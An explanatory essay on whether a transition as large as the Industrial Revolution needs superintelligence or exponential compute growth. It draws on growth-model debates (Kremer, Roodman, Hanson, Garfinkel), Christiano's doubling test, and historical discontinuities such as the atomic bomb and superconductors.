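# Does transformative change require superintelligence or exponential growth in computing?

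## What counts as transformative change, and what makes a driver necessary

Transformative change, in writing about the long-run future, means a change in human life as large as the Industrial Revolution. Some writers expect another such change, in a sharp transition that takes years or a few decades rather than the centuries earlier revolutions took. Their best-known accounts rest on superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains) or on exponential growth in compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI systems. Other accounts start from AI that only matches human workers, factories that build more factories, machines that place molecules one by one, or copied or enhanced human brains. If any of these could cause transformative change alone, it could happen without superintelligence or exponential growth in compute.

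Such a transition is popularly called "the singularity", a word that has carried two meanings. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting it, and his sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, supports reading the remark as one about technology in general, since it described the crisis as an accelerating industrial revolution that had run out of geographical and political room.

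In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted von Neumann's word "singularity" but narrowed its meaning. He acknowledged that von Neumann appeared to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

Vinge's singularity requires superintelligence by definition, so his usage doesn't establish what could cause transformative change. If robot factories run by software no cleverer than a good foreman doubled the world economy every two years, that growth would not count as a singularity in his sense. His parenthetical remark about the glut of riches is more interesting because it makes a causal claim. He allows for a great deal of technical change without superintelligence, but guesses that people would fail to absorb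 it.

People still conflate the two meanings of "singularity." In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also described progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is closer to von Neumann's accelerating technology than to Vinge's runaway. Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared this with remarks by other technology executives and found that they used the same terms for different positions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, complained that none of the people making the claim had defined the term. For a question about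 what causes transformative change, it is better to define the change by its size and speed than to call it a singularity.

### How large the change has to be

The usual benchmark comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The benchmark isn't specific to AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Transformative development* applies it to developments of any kind.

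Readers tend to underestimate how large a change must be to count as transformative. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution far exceeded the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

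Some forecasters count a change as transformative if it raises the growth rate of world output about tenfold. If output grows by 3 percent a year, it doubles in a little over 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in about 2.6 years and grows more than a hundredfold in 18 years.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives the transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the driving technology, perhaps as an advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry. None of these requires superintelligence, and Karnofsky stressed that a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities. But he added that AI able to do most jobs would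 probably far surpass people in some domains, so the border between superintelligence and human-level AI, which does people's work about as well as they do, may be blurred in practice.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought a single threshold was too coarse. They distinguish three levels of transformative change, all practically irreversible, by how broad and how extreme the change is. Nuclear weapons are the model for "narrowly" transformative technology because they irreversibly changed warfare but little else. Electricity belongs at the middle level because it reached nearly every part of life. Only the top level, "radically" transformative, matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions and corresponds to Karnofsky's benchmark.

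They could find no single technology to serve as a historical model for change at that top level. Historians disagree about whether even the steam engine alone would have been enough, and the great changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions. That is a reason to be cautious about any claim that one invention must come first.

### Speed, and the doubling test

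A change can be enormous but slow. The move to farming, for example, took thousands of years. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a sudden jump in one measured trend, equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 100 units in one year, the jump equals fifty years of progress. Such a jump may still matter little to the rest of the world. A transformation could also arrive without a jump in any trend, if each year's growth were only somewhat faster than the last.

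Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the most widely used test for speed in 2018. He calls a transition slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The label misleads people, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and the slow path still leads to a year in which the whole economy doubles. The test shows how abruptly growth speeds up, and whether a period of very fast growth comes before extreme growth.

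AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to longer periods in the past. It lists only two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. An earlier case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Output estimates for such remote periods are little more than educated guesses. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it was slow by Christiano's standard.

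*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a worked example to show when change counts as transformative. The example assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 100, total output follows the path below.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
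|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| −3 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| −2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| −1 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 0 to year 1. Over the four years before it, the total rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and even 1 percent annual growth in human output closes the gap. Tripling each year is therefore roughly the borderline for the total to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI added only 12.5 to the human 100, and growth over the preceding four years would have looked almost normal. Anyone watching only the total would have little warning in the first case and very little in the second.

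*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead measures speed as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. It estimates about a 50 percent chance that this takes less than three years, conditional on general AI arriving by 2100. Counting only tasks within AI research lowers the chance to about 30 percent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of starting point. This measure also doesn't apply to a transition caused by robot factories or enhanced human brains, whereas output can be compared whatever the cause.

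Output is also an imperfect measure of transformative change. If half of all goods become nearly free and the other half stay expensive, the expensive half dominates measured output, which barely reflects how far prices fell in the cheap half. The doubling test measures only how fast the economy grows, and its critics argue that the decisive event, such as an irreversible loss of human control, could come before growth changes at all.

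### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments for a sharp transition often conflate two kinds of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays fixed. With a doubling time of 20 years, it is 32 times larger after a century and about a thousand times larger after two. After a thousand years the factor is around a million billion, which is still finite, and the curve has no point where growth abruptly speeds up.

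Under hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises as the quantity rises. This can happen through a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to more of the same output, as when a larger population has more ideas and the ideas feed a larger population. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 40 years.

The hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times within 40 years. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ · 40 / (40 − t), where x₀ is the starting amount and t is the time in years. Its growth rate starts at 2.5 percent a year, reaches 5 percent at year 20 and 10 percent at year 30, and rises without limit as year 40 approaches. Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse early on. In these examples, both quantities reach twice their starting value at year 20, but by year 37.5 the exponential one has grown to 3.7 times its starting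 value and the hyperbolic one to 16 times.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, though. If they run 20, 10, 6⅔, 5 and so on (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), their sum has no upper bound, so the curve stays finite at every date. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how much each round speeds up the next.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a curve of this kind must fail before its end date. The classic example is a faster-than-exponential curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* in 1960. They fitted it to 24 estimates of human population over some two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explained that the date marked the limit of the model and was never a literal prophecy. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?*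 (2026), the curve beat many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and real population fell behind it only from about 1993. Birth rates had dropped, and extra people and wealth no longer produced further population growth at the old rate. The United Nations now projects that population will peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as reported in Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

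In that case a change in behaviour broke the loop. A scarce input such as land or energy can do the same, and so can a step that takes a minimum amount of time, because an economy cannot double in a week if building a factory takes a year. But growth can still be transformative despite such a limit. If no doubling in the 40-year example can take less than one year, the quantity has already grown 32-fold when the limit binds, shortly before year 39. It then keeps doubling annually, about a thousandfold per decade, until something else stops it. It is therefore useful to know how far a proposed feedback loop would run before it met its first real constraint.

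### Necessary, sufficient and accelerating causes

A driver is necessary for a change if the change would not happen without it. It is sufficient if adding it to the world as it is would bring about the change. It only accelerates the change if the change would have happened anyway, but later or more slowly.

People often argue that a driver is sufficient for transformative change, then conclude as if they had shown that it is necessary. Vinge mentions the biologist Gunther Stent, who predicted an end of progress and named transhuman intelligence as a sufficient condition for breaking his forecast. Even if Stent was right, other things might break it too. When either of two drivers would be enough, neither is necessary. Karnofsky gives an example of a driver that accelerates change. He lists developments besides AI that could transform the world in principle, including much deeper control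 over human biology, very cheap clean energy and atomically precise manufacturing, and he expects that strong progress in AI could bring almost any of them sooner. AI would then affect when the change happened, and perhaps little else.

We can tell these apart by removing superintelligence from a proposed path to transformative change and seeing what change remains and how fast it happens. We then restore superintelligence and repeat the test without growth in compute, taking care with each removal.

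Removing superintelligence means capping the ability of any mind at about the level of the best humans, without limiting how many such minds there are. It is less clear whether the cap excludes a human-equivalent mind running very fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind run for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Karnofsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which can be read to include or exclude the fast human mind. Where a path to transformative change depends on such minds, whether it requires superintelligence may depend on the reading.

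Removing compute growth means holding the world's stock of computing power fixed, with worn-out chips replaced. The consequences depend heavily on when the stock is frozen, because it could be too small to run one human-level AI or large enough to run a billion.

A driver may be needed to invent a technology even if it isn't needed to run it. For example, a self-reproducing factory might run without superintelligence but be so hard to design that human engineers would take centuries. Superintelligence would then be necessary only for the factory to arrive early. Similarly, a path may need more compute to get started but no further increase afterwards.

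Vinge imagined a future in which hardware stops improving because people fail to automate the design work that further improvement requires. Computers become very powerful, but nothing ever "wakes up", and he thought this world would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. Compute growth matters in this scenario only because it leads to superintelligence, so removing either one results in the same stagnation. The stagnation follows only if nothing else could keep growth accelerating.

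## The Industrial Revolution: faster growth without computers

Economic growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution without superintelligence or electronic computers. The revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century, with mechanised spinning, steam engines and iron smelted with coke, and spread to western Europe and North America in the nineteenth. Because transformative change is measured against the Industrial Revolution, that period is the most direct historical evidence on whether a change that large requires superintelligence or exponential growth in computing.

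### The growth record

Britain has the fullest records, and they show slow growth. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per head grew by 0.13 percent a year in England from 1086 to 1700, and by 0.48 percent a year in Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. Even at the higher rate, output per head takes about 145 years to double. It slightly more than doubled in the six centuries before 1700, and again in the 170 years after.

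The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published estimates of gradual growth in 1992. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) rebuilt the national accounts year by year from farm, industry and service output. They estimated English growth per head at 0.20 percent a year from 1270, and found that their figure for 1700 to 1870 broadly agreed with Crafts and Harley's estimates.

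In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per head grew slightly more slowly than it had after the Black Death or the English Civil War. But population fell in both earlier periods, leaving each survivor with more land and tools, whereas in the nineteenth century output per head rose even though population was growing fast. Britain's economy also shrank less often, and Broadberry concludes that this mattered more than faster growth in good years. CAGE, a research centre at the University of Warwick, reported in 2022 that productivity growth contributed more to output per head than did increases in capital per worker, such as machinery and buildings.

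In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the economic historian Anton Howes explains why such famous inventions had so little effect on total output. An invention raises total output only in proportion to the size of the industry it improves. Even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because most of the economy was farming. Each invention also brings smaller gains as it spreads, since the people who gain most from it tend to adopt it early.

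The same change looks abrupt on a scale of thousands of years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compiles estimates of world population back to one million BC. The table gives average growth between selected dates in that series.

| Period | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% | 1,850 years |
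| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 0.06% | 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million to 900 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 0.6% | 120 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion to 3.0 billion | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3.0 billion to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |

World output rose even more steeply than population. In the series that Roodman (2020) used in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. That is a doubling about every 1,300 years before 1820 and about every 30 years afterwards.

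The early figures are very rough. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence, so it adds no evidence beyond the population estimate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote the atlas behind many of these estimates, said of their work that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The English record is much better from 1270, but manorial accounts run out in 1492 and probate inventories start only in 1553, so the historians inferred farm output for the years between from prices and wages.

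### Rival explanations

One explanation for the faster growth is energy. Before people burned coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals or wood for fires, and the supply of land limited how much they could grow. The historian E. A. Wrigley called this an organic economy and argued that Britain escaped its limits by turning to coal. Wind and water helped only a little, since nobody could store the power of a waterwheel or carry it to another valley. Garfinkel is sympathetic to the argument but notes that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, whereas world growth had already picked up between 1500 and 1800. Coal may therefore have sustained growth that something else started.

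Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes the start of this growth to trade. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade brought England a boom, especially in textiles, and pushed wages unusually high. England also had cheap coal, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself there, though it would have lost money in a country with low wages and expensive fuel. Manufacturing and trade also spread literacy and numeracy, which helped people improve the machines, and invention then sustained the growth.

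Joel Mokyr puts the most weight on "useful knowledge", knowledge about nature that people can put to work, and on the culture and institutions that encourage people to seek and share it. He argues that high wages and coal would have achieved much less in a society that did not expect material progress or reward people who pursued it. Broadberry combines the two views, arguing that innovators responded to British wages and fuel prices in a setting shaped by the Enlightenment.

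These accounts are mainly about why the change came to Britain when it did. Kremer asked why growth had been speeding up worldwide for so long, and answered that more people have more ideas.

### Kremer's loop

Kremer starts with food. In his simplest model, output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and the amount of land T:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, the percentage by which output rises when the workforce grows by 1 percent. It is less than one, so adding workers to the same land raises output less than proportionally. With land, T, fixed at 1, output per head is A · p^(α−1), which falls as the population, p, grows.

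He then adds the assumption associated with Thomas Malthus, that population rises when income per head exceeds subsistence and falls when it drops below. Writing the subsistence income as ȳ, population settles at

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

Kremer treats one-third as a generous estimate for 1−α, the share of output that goes to land. The exponent is then 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. People are no richer than their ancestors, because the larger population eats the extra food.

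The remaining step runs from people back to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An idea also costs no more to invent if a million people use it than if ten do. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and equals g · p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the steps together gives

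growth rate of population = g · p / (1−α).

Suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 0.02 percent a year. With an exponent of 3, population grows by 0.06 percent a year. Once the population reaches 200 million, there are twice as many potential inventors, so technology improves by 0.04 percent a year and population grows by 0.12 percent. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is hyperbolic growth.

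The economist Charles Jones objected to the strong assumption that ideas come as easily as ever. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, progress slows in percentage terms unless the number of inventors keeps rising. Kremer also worked through this case and found that the growth rate of population rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 1.6 instead of 2. Growth is still faster than exponential. It can therefore keep accelerating even if ideas become considerably harder to find, as long as new ideas continue to increase the population.

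Ideas cross borders, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world. His prediction applies to individual societies only if they had no contact with each other. Among such societies, he found that those with larger starting populations had faster growth in population and technology.

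### Why the loop stopped

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to any improvement in technology, but real families take years to raise children. Once technology improved fast enough, population could not keep up, and income per head rose. At high incomes, families responded to further increases by having fewer children, so population growth fell and more output no longer led to more people.

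World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote in 2020. Output kept growing, and rich societies spent part of it on research and education, but they no longer turned it into a proportionally larger number of potential inventors. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change in family size can explain two facts that otherwise seem to conflict. World output accelerated over 10,000 years, yet output per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150. (AI workers, if they could replace human ones, would be a population that could again grow with output.)

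### One accelerating curve, or several steps

Roodman tested whether a single accelerating process could describe world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. He estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. He also added random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague or a run of good inventions in one century affects output in the next.

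When the fitted model is projected forward from 2019, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, a simulated explosion turned into a crash. The narrow range of dates doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the model has the right form.

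When Roodman reran the model from 10,000 BC, one simulated world took off by 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000. If the model is right, a take-off was almost certain eventually, but random shocks could have shifted it by thousands of years.

The Industrial Revolution fits the single curve poorly. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 only and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the earlier surge. Three high results in a row are unlikely to be chance, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the simulations.

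*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) had proposed an alternative model that predicts such breaks. It describes two million years of output as a series of modes, each with a fixed doubling time. In Hanson's preferred version, hunting economies doubled every 224,000 years, farming economies doubled every 909 years, and industrial economies are approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each new mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry arrived more gradually because it worked alongside farming, and each improved the other.

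If another growth mode sped growth up by as much as past ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later abstract, Hanson gives the doubling time in days. His estimates of when the next mode might start depend on what he assumes the modes have in common. Two of the estimated dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he made the estimates, and others are 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson's curves fit the past closely, with an average error of under 2 percent against 10 percent for a simple hyperbola, but they also have more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. His preferred version has fit less well since he published it. In that version, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. According to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. There is even less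 evidence for a forecast of the next mode's speed, which extrapolates from two or three earlier transitions.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration in growth before the modern era. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also took the population data up to 1700 at face value and estimated how strongly the growth rate depended on population, getting an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and excludes the value of one in Kremer's simple model. Some researchers track ancient populations using counts of radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel thought these counts fit a few separate surges slightly better than a long acceleration, though he gave about a one-third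 chance that they provide no evidence either way.

He leans towards a one-off phase change, in which societies removed some barrier or passed some tipping point within a few centuries. He says most prominent economic historians give this kind of explanation. It is supported by how local the revolution was. British inventors produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. That would be surprising if invention depended only on population size. Modern history also shows that barriers other than a small population can hold growth down for decades, as in North Korea, where growth may have been about a tenth of South Korea's for much of its history.

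In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano agreed that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy but thought that growth must have sped up at some point before industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would mean growth of about 13,000-fold, whereas Kremer's figures show about 42-fold. But Christiano also calculated that if population only doubled from AD 1 to 1500, the same rate would give about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is much easier to believe. A moderate error in the estimate for AD 1 could therefore remove most of the evidence for early acceleration.

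Christiano also replied that three separate growth modes need more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve, and that they fit the gradual acceleration after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a change lasting several centuries need not look like one clean exponential replacing another, particularly when inventions spread unevenly and new crops from the Americas were feeding more people in Europe and China.

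Roodman pointed out that rejecting an exponent of one doesn't rule out acceleration, because any value above zero produces it. He also found the growth modes hard to justify in theory. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials means a tiny industrial economy existed in the Stone Age and took thousands of years to become visible. Still, Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes, as his own results for 1820 to 1913 suggest. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the idea of a long feedback loop, calls the data only a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

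Of the two accelerations, only the one after 1500 is well established. This weakens Kremer's loop as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution, but it has less effect on whether to expect another acceleration. Garfinkel himself says that if growth has jumped twice, a natural extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more jump. AI Impacts notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* that if growth comes in modes, forecasters should expect slower growth while the present mode lasts, and possibly a much faster change when it ends.

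### A change at human speed

The Industrial Revolution passes the removal test under all of these explanations. Coal, high wages, useful knowledge and a larger population all worked through people of ordinary ability, and none involved a computer. A change of this size therefore requires neither superintelligence nor growing compute. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) agrees with the statistician Shalizi that the singularity has already happened, during the long nineteenth century.

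The Industrial Revolution was much slower than the transitions people now forecast, though. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year, so most of the 19 percent would have to come from output per head. In Britain, output per head grew at about a fortieth of the required rate between 1700 and 1870. A feedback loop that depends on population growth is also limited by how long children take to grow up, however good the ideas are.

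Roodman and Hanson project far faster growth by extrapolating past growth. Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion. Hanson cites predictions that computers will replace most human labour, and mentions speculation about still faster growth from nanotechnology. The world economy has never doubled in a few years while people did all the thinking and most of the work, so the Industrial Revolution does not show that a transition within a decade is possible without superintelligence or more compute.

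## Nuclear weapons and other sudden jumps in a single technology

The Industrial Revolution gradually raised growth across whole economies, while the atomic bomb was a sudden jump in a single technology. Less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, the bomb released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives.

### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split into lighter ones, a process they called fission, and had released a great deal of energy. Experiments in 1939 showed that fission also releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction.

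Physicists then took the idea of a bomb seriously, but governments were slower to commit. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer* credits that report, and three from the US National Academy of Sciences, with persuading President Roosevelt.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, spent most of its money producing fissile material. Its engineers enriched uranium by several methods at once and made plutonium in reactors. The historian Richard Rhodes says in an account published by the Nuclear Museum that Glenn Seaborg's group scaled up plutonium processing a million times or more, from microscopic samples to an enormous plant. The project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

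### Energy and cost

The usual measure of an explosive's strength is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, or two doublings. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes eleven more doublings, which would have taken over 5,000 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

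Cost did not clearly jump. The same study compares prices per ton of TNT equivalent, in roughly 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

This is weak evidence, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The estimated cost of one more bomb comes from the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who told an admiral before take-off that the bomb cost about $25 million. The prices for chemical explosives cover only the explosive material, whereas those for atomic bombs cover more of the weapon.

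They also leave out the cost of getting explosives to the target. In Senate testimony in December 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, cited a wartime figure of $10 a pound for delivering ordinary explosive to the enemy. He guessed that atomic weapons were 10 to 100 times cheaper (testimony reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, 2019).

His figure comes to $20,000 a ton. A $25 million bomb with the power of 20,000 tons of TNT costs $1,250 a ton in the same money, or one-sixteenth as much, excluding the cost of flying it to the target. But The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of developing the bomb at $2 billion, about nine days of war spending. Spread over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946, that is about $11,000 a ton, which removes most of the advantage. Atomic weapons became much cheaper per ton only after the development had been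 paid for.

### Why there were no feeble atomic bombs

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump in energy mainly to physics. Completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, compared with 4.6 megajoules from a kilogram of TNT. None of the energy sources she compares falls between the strongest chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

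But a better energy source doesn't always produce a jump. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars beat them only narrowly, then kept improving. Grace argues that atomic bombs could not have started out weak and then improved, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. In a smaller amount of material, too many neutrons escape before they split another nucleus.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that nuclear bombs can be very weak. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that its power per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons, and that weak bombs would have come first only if they had been significantly easier to make. The gap between chemical and nuclear energy therefore explains the jump better than critical mass does.

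Grace thinks the size of the Manhattan Project affected when the bomb arrived more than it affected the bomb's power. Around half the project's cost came from pursuing several enrichment methods in parallel, and other countries later built bombs for much less. A small team working for centuries would still have gone from no atomic bomb to a powerful one.

### AI Impacts' search for other jumps

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for similar jumps in other technologies. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking acquaintances, posting questions online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths.

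AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the team measured the size of a jump in years. At each data point, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential. They then calculated how long the new gain would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years it actually took. In 1987, for example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from 35 to 93 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the team counted it as a 140-year jump.

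AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts 88 jumps worth ten or more years of progress. The team called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a century, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Date | Event | Trend | Jump in years |
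|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
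| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

### Causes of the jumps

Superconductors carry current without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which they work jumped after a surprise in basic physics, as happened with explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the accepted theory seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and they soon found related ceramics that worked at much higher temperatures. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

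The faster rate didn't last. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that the record at ordinary pressure had stood at 133 kelvin since 1993. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 kelvin by compressing a ceramic and rapidly releasing the pressure, as they report in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026). The resulting state is fragile, and *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that it remains stable for at least about three days at 77 kelvin. The gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years averages 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986. If the faster rate had continued, the record would have passed room temperature around 2021.

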